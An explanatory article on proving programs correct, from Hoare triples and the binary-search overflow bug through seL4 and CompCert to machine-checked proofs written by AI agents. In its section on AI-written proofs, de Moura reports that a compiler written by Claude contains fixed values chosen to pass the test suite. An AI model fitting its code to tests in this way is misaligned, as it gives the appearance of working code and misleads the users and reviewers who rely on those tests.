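# Whether human-level performance on professional tasks can be proved correct, and what verification contributes to reliable systems

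## What it means to prove a program correct or to test it

A program is correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Computer scientists check this in two main ways. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Testing runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with right answers. Both methods developed around conventional software, where somebody can usually say exactly what a right answer is. AI systems now also do professional work, such as drafting contracts, for which nobody has written down in full what a right answer is.

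Proof works well for a sorting routine, which takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. A mathematician can state that requirement in two lines. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, proved that a Java version of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms is correct. Schmitt and Ulbrich, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, did the same for a heavily optimised sorting routine in Java's standard library. They also found that a claim in the source code's comments was false, although the code itself was correct.

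A system that drafts contracts from descriptions of deals must follow some exact rules. Every defined term needs a definition, the parties' names must match throughout, and the dates must be consistent. A programmer could write these rules as a specification and prove that a program enforces them. But a draft could obey them all and still leave the client with no remedy if the other side fails to pay. Two good lawyers may also disagree about which of two drafts is better. Nobody can prove that the system drafts good contracts until somebody defines a good contract in mathematically exact terms.

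### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

The specification of a routine usually has two parts. The precondition describes what must be true when the routine starts, and the postcondition what must be true when it finishes. The computer scientist Tony Hoare joined the two in a single notation in 1969, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Its modern form is the Hoare triple:

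{P} C {Q}

Here P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C completes. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a true triple about a program that adds one to x. It does not specify the result if x starts with any other value.

The postcondition Q must be chosen carefully. If the only postcondition for sorting were that the output is in ascending order, a routine that overwrites the whole array with zeros would satisfy it. When Hoare and Foley proved the sorting program Quicksort correct in 1971, they therefore used two conditions, which Apt and Olderog call *Sorted* and *Perm* in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019). *Sorted* requires ascending order within the chosen bounds. *Perm* requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input within those bounds, with everything outside them untouched.

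Even this pair does not guarantee that a sort is stable, meaning that it keeps items with equal keys in their original order. Stability matters to an accountant who sorts invoices by date and then by customer. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) reports that most existing formal proofs about mergesort, another standard algorithm, do not establish stability.

Specifications of the same program can differ greatly, so a claim that it was proved correct is incomplete without the specification. TimSort, the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, is an example. De Gouw and de Boer, who estimate that billions of machines use it, tried to prove it correct and failed because it contained a bug that could make it read or write outside an array. They repaired the bug and proved that the repaired version never makes that error, but, as *A bargain for mergesorts* points out, they did not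 prove that it sorts.

### Programs that never finish

A Hoare triple describes the state on completion and leaves open whether completion ever comes. Apt and Olderog therefore distinguish two readings:

- **Partial correctness:** every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P, and that ends, ends in a state satisfying Q.
- **Total correctness:** every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P does end, and ends in a state satisfying Q.

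A program that loops forever is partially correct for any specification whatever, since it never finishes with a wrong answer. Hoare's own example is less extreme. It divides x by y, both whole numbers from zero upwards, by repeated subtraction:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

Hoare proved that if a program for dividing x by y through repeated subtraction finishes, then x = r + y·q and r < y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. With x = 17 and y = 5, the loop subtracts three times and leaves q = 3 and r = 2. With y = 0, it subtracts zero forever. The partial-correctness triple is still true in that case, without any precondition, because it only describes the result if the program finishes. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. Proving this takes the precondition y > 0 and the further argument that r shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below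 zero, so the loop must end.

The proof handles the loop with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. If I is the invariant, B the loop's condition and S its body, Hoare's rule is:

from {I and B} S {I}, conclude {I} while B do S {I and not B}

In the division program, the invariant is x = r + y·q. For 17 and 5, it is 17 = 17 + 5·0 at the start, then 17 = 12 + 5·1, then 17 = 7 + 5·2, and finally 17 = 2 + 5·3. Proving that any single pass preserves the equation proves that any number of passes do, so a proof of a dozen lines can cover infinitely many inputs.

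### What a passed test adds

A passed test covers only the input tested. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a program that should add 1 to each number in a non-empty list and then take the average. A buggy version adds 1 to the total instead, so it returns 1/2 for the list [0, 0], where the right answer is 1. The two versions always agree on one-element lists, because adding 1 to the only element also adds 1 to the total. Even a million tests on one-element lists would therefore miss the bug.

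A single failed test shows that something is wrong, whereas Lahiri warns that a failed attempt at proof may only mean that the search for a proof was too weak. In a memoir of work on both methods, Donaldson (2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

### Binary search and the midpoint bug

Binary search finds a key in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the stretch that could still contain it:

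```
low = 0; high = length - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The precondition is that the array is in ascending order. The postcondition is that the routine returns a position of the key if the array contains it, and "not found" otherwise. The loop invariant is that if the key is in the array, it appears somewhere from position low to position high.

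This is true at the start, when low and high mark the two ends of the array. If the element at mid is smaller than the key, everything to its left is also too small, because the array is in ascending order. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore discards no position where the key could be. For the same reason, high can safely move to mid - 1 when the element is too large. If low passes high, the stretch is empty and "not found" is the right answer. The search must also end, because mid always lies between low and high, so every pass that does not find the key shortens the stretch by at least one position.

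The programmer Jon Bentley proved a version of this routine correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it contained a bug. He had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

The fault is in the line that computes mid. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits, and the largest is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, their sum is 3,500,000,000, which does not fit. The machine wraps it round to −794,967,296 and halves that to get −397,483,648, when the midpoint should be 1,750,000,000. Java then stops with an error, because no array has a negative position, while in C the consequences are unpredictable. The bug can occur only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable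 when Bentley wrote the book.

The proof fails at the claim that mid lies between low and high, which is true of mathematical integers but not of 32-bit integers. Hoare had described this danger in 1969, listing three things a computer might do when a result is too large: stop, substitute the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. Binary search fails in each case. If the computer stops, the search ends before it is finished. If it substitutes the largest number, the sum above becomes 2,147,483,647 and mid becomes 1,073,741,823, which is to the left of low. If the key is further right, the routine resets low to 1,073,741,824, computes the same mid again and never stops. Java wraps round, and the program crashes. The routine doesn't return a wrong position in any of these cases, so the partial-correctness triple still holds even though the search fails.

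Bloch's repair computes mid as low + (high − low)/2. In the example, that is 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000, and no intermediate result exceeds high. The article also offered a repair for C, but a reader pointed out in 2008 that it wasn't guaranteed to work, because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

Bloch concluded that proof is not enough and that programmers must also test. The advice is sound, but testing had missed this bug too, and for the same reason: nobody tried an array of a billion elements. A proof that used the rules of 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the midpoint line, showing where the error was. A program is correct only relative to a specification and a model of the machine. The accuracy of that model is part of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for its conclusion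 to hold for the running system.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification describes what people wanted. The routine that fills an array with zeros passes verification against "the output is in ascending order", but it fails validation, as anybody who used it to sort a customer list would discover at once.

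No proof about the program can close this gap, because the proof takes the specification as given. Hoare wrote that what matters most about a program is whether it carries out its user's intentions. His method of proof applies only if somebody can describe those intentions rigorously, as assertions about the values of variables. Donaldson similarly notes that when an automatic checker reports that a protocol does not conform to its specification, the bug may be in either one. A few minutes' thought about *Sorted* and *Perm* is enough to meet most of Hoare's condition for sorting, but meeting it for contracts is nearly all of the difficulty.

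### Early history

The idea of proving programs is about as old as the stored-program computer. On 24 June 1949, at a Cambridge conference for the new EDSAC machine, Turing presented *Checking a large routine*. He proposed that programmers attach to a routine definite assertions that a colleague could check one by one, along with a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. His example computed the factorial n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. The text, reproduced in Leroy (2021), *How can we reason about software?*, mentions that the result must be less than 2⁴⁰ and adds that "this condition has been ignored". The first factorial to exceed this limit is 15!. One of the first program proofs therefore ignored the kind of limit that Bentley and Bloch later overlooked. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, developed the idea into a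 formal method for flowcharts, with a logical proposition on every arrow, and credited earlier ideas of Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Two years later Hoare adapted the method to programs written as text, and it spread in that form.

### From sorting to professional work

A probabilistic output is right with some probability and is not fixed by a specification the system has been proved to meet. A contract drafted by an AI system is an example, although some programs that make random choices do have exact specifications. Human-level performance means results at least as good as those of a stated group of people on a stated population of tasks, judged by a stated method.

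Whether anyone could prove such a claim, or only measure it, depends on several questions that hardly arise for sorting. What must people still take on trust after a computer has checked every step of a proof, and does it matter if an AI system wrote the proof? How can people find out whether a specification describes what they wanted? How much confidence does a given number of passed tests justify, and what can anyone prove about a program that is right only some of the time? When nobody can prove a system correct in advance, engineers may still be able to check each output as it appears, or surround the unproved part with parts they have proved correct.

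## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it takes on trust

Hoare worked out his proofs by hand, which is practical for a loop of a few lines. A proof about thousands of lines of code is so long that its human author will make mistakes, so programmers have a computer check the steps. They either annotate the program for an automatic solver or build the proof themselves in a proof assistant. Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

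### Annotations and automatic solvers

In Dafny, SPARK (a subset of the Ada language) and Verus (a tool for the Rust language), the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in the code. A tool then generates verification conditions, which are logical formulas without loops or assignments. If they are all true, the program meets its specification.

Take Hoare's division program, with the precondition x ≥ 0 and y > 0 and the invariant x = r + y·q and r ≥ 0. It needs four verification conditions:

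1. At the start: if x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = x + y·0 and x ≥ 0.
2. On each pass: if x = r + y·q, r ≥ 0 and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1) and r − y ≥ 0.
3. At the end: if x = r + y·q, r ≥ 0 and y > r, then x = r + y·q and r < y.
4. For termination: if y > 0 and y ≤ r, then 0 ≤ r − y < r.

The tool finds the second condition by working backwards. The invariant must be true after the assignment r := r − y, so the tool replaces r with r − y in the invariant. It treats q := q + 1 the same way.

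The tool passes the negation of each formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. If no values satisfy the negation, the formula is true for all values. If the programmer has forgotten to require y > 0, the solver can return y = 0 and r = 5, which make the fourth condition fail because 5 − 0 is not less than 5.

With this approach, the programmer never writes a proof but has little control over the solver. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a previously successful proof fail. Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, reported that verified code in its production projects stopped verifying after small edits that seemed unrelated. Engineers on its authorization engine said the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases. The solver and the tool that generates the conditions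 are also large programs, and both belong to the trusted base.

### Proof assistants and proof checkers

In a proof assistant, the user states a theorem and then gives commands that break it into smaller goals. To prove the division program correct, the user might ask for induction on the number of passes. The assistant replaces the theorem with two goals: the invariant is true after zero passes, and if it is true after n passes, it is true after n + 1. The user keeps giving commands until no goals remain.

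Some of these commands start long and complicated searches. Nobody has to trust the searches, because the proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from a short list of logical rules. A bug in a search can waste the user's time, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false theorem. Isabelle can also export its proofs for a separate program to check. *seL4*, an account of a large Isabelle proof, estimates that such a program would need only a few hundred lines of code.

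The price is labour. According to Tan, published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for every line of code.

### Why no tool can decide every case

People have to supply invariants and commands because no procedure can settle these questions for all programs. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

If a program H(p, x) could always determine correctly whether program p stops on input x, we could use it to write a program D that takes a program p and runs H(p, p). D loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it does not". When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if H's output was "it does not" and loops if H's output was "it stops". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

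Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Sorts every list" is an example, while "contains forty lines" is not covered, since it concerns the program's text. The proof turns a procedure for deciding the property into one for the halting problem. Suppose that a program which loops forever lacks the property and that some program g has it. Given p and x, build a new program that first runs p on x and then behaves like g. The new program has the property exactly when p stops on x. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide halting. (If the looping program does have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

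Both theorems show that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. People can still prove particular programs correct, and the shrinking r proves that the division program stops. In practice, automatic tools stop without an answer on some programs, raise false alarms about others, or need the programmer's help.

A computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state the computer can reach. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to examine in practice. Programmers who want a proof do better to write code that is easy to prove correct.

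### Refinement

Proving every property directly about thousands of lines of C would be very laborious. Refinement lets people prove most properties about a simpler model and then transfer them to the code. A program refines a model if the model allows everything the program can do.

In the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, each level of description specifies details that the level above leaves open. The kernel must choose which thread, or running task, gets the processor next. The abstract model permits any thread that is ready to run. In a more detailed model, the highest-priority threads take turns, and the C code implements the same rule with arrays and pointers.

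The usual method of proof is forward simulation. The prover defines a relation R between the program's states s and the model's states σ, which requires everything visible from outside to be equal. After showing that the starting states are related, the prover must establish this for every possible step:

if R(s, σ) and the program can go from s to s′, then the model can go from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′).

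By induction, every run of the program then matches a run of the model with the same visible results. If no run of the model produces a particular visible result, no run of the program does either.

Secrecy does not always carry over in this way. For example, a program that outputs one bit of a password conforms to a model that may output any bit.

### seL4

A kernel runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so any bug in it can damage the whole system. A microkernel contains only the functions that need this access. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof in Isabelle that the C code of the seL4 microkernel refines an abstract specification of what each kernel call does. This follows because the code refines a more detailed model, which in turn refines the specification.

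The theorem covers both malicious and well-behaved programs, because the model lets user programs change any memory they can access. If the proof's assumptions are true, no program can crash the kernel, every kernel call finishes, and the kernel never reads outside an array. It also has no errors from integer overflow, the fault that broke binary search. The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind, so it runs on one processor, keeps interrupts mostly switched off, and avoids some features of C, such as `goto`.

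The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Donaldson puts the refinement proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 200,000 with the supporting libraries. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two and a half for designing, writing and testing the kernel. Of those 20, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Relating the C code to the detailed model uncovered 160 bugs, and testing, early use and static analysis (automatic inspection of the code) had caught only 16 of them.

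In 2009 the theorem covered about 7,500 lines of the C code. The team took on trust the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code, cache management and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so it no longer depends on the C compiler. They also proved properties of access control and information flow. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* project page lists further proofs about system start-up and other processors.

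### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler that translates a large subset of C into assembly code. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved it correct in Rocq, then called Coq. If S is the source program and T the code that CompCert produces from it, the theorem is:

if compilation succeeds and S is safe, every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S.

In CompCert's theorem, a program's behaviour means whether it finishes and what inputs and outputs occur along the way. A program is safe if it never performs an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array. If a program is unsafe, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the compiled code runs. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so people have to use and test CompCert to find out whether it accepts the programs they need.

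Donaldson attributes around 6,000 of the development's 42,000 lines to the compiler, 4,000 to definitions of the languages and 32,000 to the correctness proof. By 2011, the development had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*). The original proof did not cover the parser, which reads the program text, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final executable. It also relied on the tools that turn the compiler's Rocq source into a runnable program.

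### The trusted base, layer by layer

Proofs like these depend on several things that they do not establish:

- The theorem statement. The proof checker confirms only the theorem as written, so people must read it, along with every definition it uses. If it omits a requirement, so does the proof.
- The model of the language or processor. The seL4 team described a subset of C mathematically and added assumptions about one compiler and one family of chips. If the real ones differ from the description, the proof is about a different machine.
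- The compiler. A proof about source code applies to the executable only if the compiler translates it faithfully. Engineers can remove this assumption by proving the compiler correct or by proving the binary directly.
- The hardware. Memory must keep the values that the program stores in it, and the processor must carry out instructions as its manual describes.
- The proof checker. If it has a bug, it could accept a false theorem.
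- The unproved code around the proved part, which may read files, receive messages or start the system.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that nobody needs to review the proofs, but the definitions, the models and the provers are hard to check, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. Even a proof about a binary relies on a model of the processor and, for an ordinary Linux program, on a model of how Linux runs programs. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties proved instead.

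The models also limit which attacks a proof can exclude. Suppose a routine compares a typed password with the stored one and stops at the first wrong character. It can meet its specification, because it accepts the right password and rejects all others. An attacker who measures how long each rejection takes can still work out the password one character at a time. Most functional specifications omit timing, so proving that the routine meets its specification does not rule out this leak. *seL4* likewise warns that its model may be too coarse to rule out covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information between programs.

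Hardware faults can break a proof's assumptions. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't apply to a machine under this attack.

### Bugs found in verified software

Two groups of researchers have looked for bugs in software that others had proved correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program must have exactly one meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and any dependence on its 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

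Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some inputs and silently produced wrong code on others.

CompCert had wrong-code bugs too, but not in the parts that Leroy's team had proved. Six were in its unproved front end, which handles the program before the verified stages. One made CompCert evaluate −1 <= (1 && x) to 0, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. The model didn't limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert generated invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected.

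Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, but none in those of CompCert. They spent about six years of processor time trying to make its development version produce wrong code, without success. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result is no evidence about how CompCert handles those. For the features Csmith did cover, this is about as good a result as testing can give.

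Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. They found 16 bugs in total:

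| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code: communication | 5 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed on a partial one |
| Connecting code: disk | 3 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Connecting code: resource limits | 3 | A Verdi function ran out of stack memory if a recovering server was over 500,000 requests behind |
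| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool misread a crash of the prover as success, so false claims could pass |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once |
| Protocols | 0 | None |

The stack-memory bug occurred in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The proof assumed unlimited stack memory, much as Bentley's proof of binary search assumed integers of unlimited size.

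For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals, since those systems are far larger and have many more users than the three verified research prototypes. Still, protocols are hard to get right, and a long search found no errors in the proved ones. The prototypes' bugs were in other components, which typically came to only a few hundred lines of code. A team with a finished proof should therefore spend its testing time there, on the code and assumptions that connect the proved part to everything else.

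### The objection from social checking and maintenance

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), argued that proof would never do for programming what it does for mathematics. Their argument has four premises:

1. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it, use it and find the mistakes in it.
2. Proofs about programs are long, dull and specific to one program, so nobody will give them this attention.
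3. Real programs change all the time, and a changed program is no easier to verify than the original.
4. The specifications of many real programs are themselves very complex.

An earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* concluded more bluntly that verification "is bound to fail in its primary purpose".

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between engineers who ignore verification altogether and its most naive supporters.

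Proof checkers have since weakened the second premise. Few people will ever read 200,000 lines of Isabelle, but nobody needs to, because a program can check every line. People still have to examine the theorem statement, the models and the unproved code, and for the best-known projects they have done so. Reviewers studied CompCert and seL4, other teams built on them, and outside groups such as Yang's tried to break them and reported the failures they found. This is very close to the social process that the 1979 paper describes. A 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quoted the finding that CompCert had withstood six years' worth of testing. Less prominent projects rarely get this much attention, and a proof checker does not make a complex specification easier to judge.

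The seL4 team's records show that verifying a changed program was easier than starting again, contrary to the premise about change, but the effort could be far out of proportion to the size of the change. When the team added a call that combines several existing ones, the design and code took a day and the proof took less than a person-week. A new way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but upset assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Donaldson expects the objection to be much weaker if AI systems can repair proofs automatically.

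### The objection from physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows what follows from axioms, and it gives certainty only about the abstract objects those axioms describe. A running program, however, is a physical process in a machine. Observation can support the claim that the machine behaves as the axioms describe, but no one can prove it. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do.

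Klein writes in *Correct OS kernel?* that "programs are just mathematics in the end", which is the view Fetzer was attacking, but Klein's team accepts Fetzer's conclusion. In their 2009 paper, they write that "verification can never be absolute" and list what they assume about the compiler and the hardware. They claim only that the kernel behaves as specified if the machine matches the model.

A conditional claim can still be useful. Civil engineers calculate the load a bridge can carry from a mathematical model of steel, and they test the steel separately. Similarly, a processor's makers and users can test whether it follows its manual, and the results apply to every program that runs on it. Without a proof, engineers would also have to test each program for mistakes in its own logic.

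Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee the behaviour of a physical computer. CompCert's processor model left out a 16-bit limit and Verdi's proof left out stack memory, and both differences between the abstract machine and the actual one caused real failures. But the bug studies found no errors in CompCert's proved optimisations or in the three proved protocols, so the proofs removed most of the mistakes that programmers usually make in those parts.

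## Proofs that AI systems write about software

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that verifying seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. Few organisations would pay for that much work on ordinary software. In 2026, AI agents (language models that run programs and act on the results over many steps) began to finish large proofs in weeks. Language models make frequent mistakes, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so the author's reliability hardly matters.

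### Why the author can be unreliable

Users do not have to trust a language model that proposes proofs, or the automatic searches in a proof assistant, because a checker tests each proof. If the checker rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and tries again.

Suppose a model proves a theorem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. It then needs 20 attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The failures waste only computing time. A model that drafted contracts with the same success rate would be useless, since a lawyer would have to read every draft to find the good ones.

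The checker can't guarantee that the model will find a proof, because the theorem may be false or too hard for the model. In 2026, one AI system proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4, far more than earlier language models or Isabelle's automatic search had proved. People had already divided the seL4 proof into those theorems, which is a large part of the work.

### The argument for proving AI-written code

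Kleppmann argues on economic grounds that, for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs cheaper and produces a great deal of code that needs checking. Kleppmann would rather have the AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to code written by a person. Programmers would read the specification and ignore the code, just as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

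De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that an AI system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, and that an attacker who knows the tests can plant a bug they don't detect. As an example, he cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can compile Linux, but de Moura says it contains fixed values chosen to pass the test suite. A proof covers every input, so code that is correct only on the test cases could not be proved correct.

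Kleppmann and de Moura both accept that somebody still has to write the specification. Kleppmann thinks this is far easier than writing the proof by hand. De Moura suggests a shortcut in which the user and the AI system first write a slow program that is obviously correct. The AI system would then write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number.

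De Moura also warns against buying the AI system and the verification from the same company, and wants an open-source proof checker with several independent versions. He created Lean and so has a stake in this advice, but it applies equally to other proof assistants with small checkers.

### lean-zip

De Moura's main evidence is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write it with little human guidance. Claude wrote the program, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The most important one is:

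for every byte string d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level ℓ, decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

The limit of 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, comes from how Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human author would have removed it.

This round-trip theorem guarantees that compressing data doesn't lose any of it. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover how decompress handles a damaged file or one made by another program. The evidence that lean-zip handles ordinary zlib files comes from the tests.

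kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program automatically on very many random or mutated inputs. The blog's author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent running the attack wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two faults outside the proved part.

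One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which Claude had proved no theorems about. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's real size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for basic jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using 64-bit arithmetic that wraps round at 2⁶⁴. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum of 2⁶⁴ + 23 wrapped to 23, and the program then tried to read up to n bytes into a 23-byte space. This is the same mistake as in binary search, and it was present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

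The round-trip theorem explains only part of the clean result for lean-zip's own code, because most fuzzing inputs are malformed files, which the theorem does not cover. The Claude agent, still unaware of the proofs, credited the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any program written in Lean.

### From fuzz harness to theorem

A proof about the compiled executable would have had to deal with the runtime, because the runtime is part of the machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, produced in collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

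Most libraries have no formal specification. But these 123 take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, so each has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that feeds fuzzing inputs into the library through a chosen series of calls. A harness for an image library might open the input as an image, decode it and close it, while the fuzzer watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a theorem in four steps:

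1. They compile the library and the harness into one executable for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 design in most PCs. The compiler adds checks that stop the program at once if it accesses memory wrongly or performs an undefined operation.
2. A tool combines the executable with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. It states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. This must be true for every response from the operating system, and every placement of the program in memory, that the models allow.
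3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool generates a new theorem from the repaired executable, and Claude proves that one instead.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs smaller than 64 MB, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Some harnesses also check results. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses it and stops with an error when the result differs from the original, a proof that the harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original input.

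Anthropic's project to formally verify existing software with AI covered 239 harnesses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical proof has 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to the report. Anyone can rerun the checker on the proofs for the 32 libraries that the project has released.

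Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process, including some that had gone undetected for years. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to generate. The bugs included security flaws, such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This is a much stronger result than lean-zip's round-trip proof, because two functions that return their input unchanged would pass the round trip without conforming to the standard.

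For most of the libraries, though, the theorem rules out only crashes and similar errors. An image library could satisfy it and still show every picture upside down. Each proof also covers only the sequence of calls in its harness, and other programs may call the library differently.

The models cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs, so the proof does not directly apply to the different executable that people run when they install one of these libraries on an ordinary laptop. This restriction may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program.

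Cost also limits the method. Suppliers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text, and proofs of this length use a great many. Lim and colleagues say the method needs improvements, including cheaper proof generation and reuse of proofs, so that an agent can prove a component once for all the libraries that share it.

### Signal's encryption

The messaging app Signal needs more from its code than freedom from crashes, since a program that sent every message unencrypted might never crash. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs by Google DeepMind's agents about libsignal, the software library that carries out Signal's encryption. The proofs concern the machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. They cover the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which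 keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The agents proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the key that the handshake produces.
- Authentication: an attacker cannot pose as one of the two people.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secret again once the devices have exchanged new ones.

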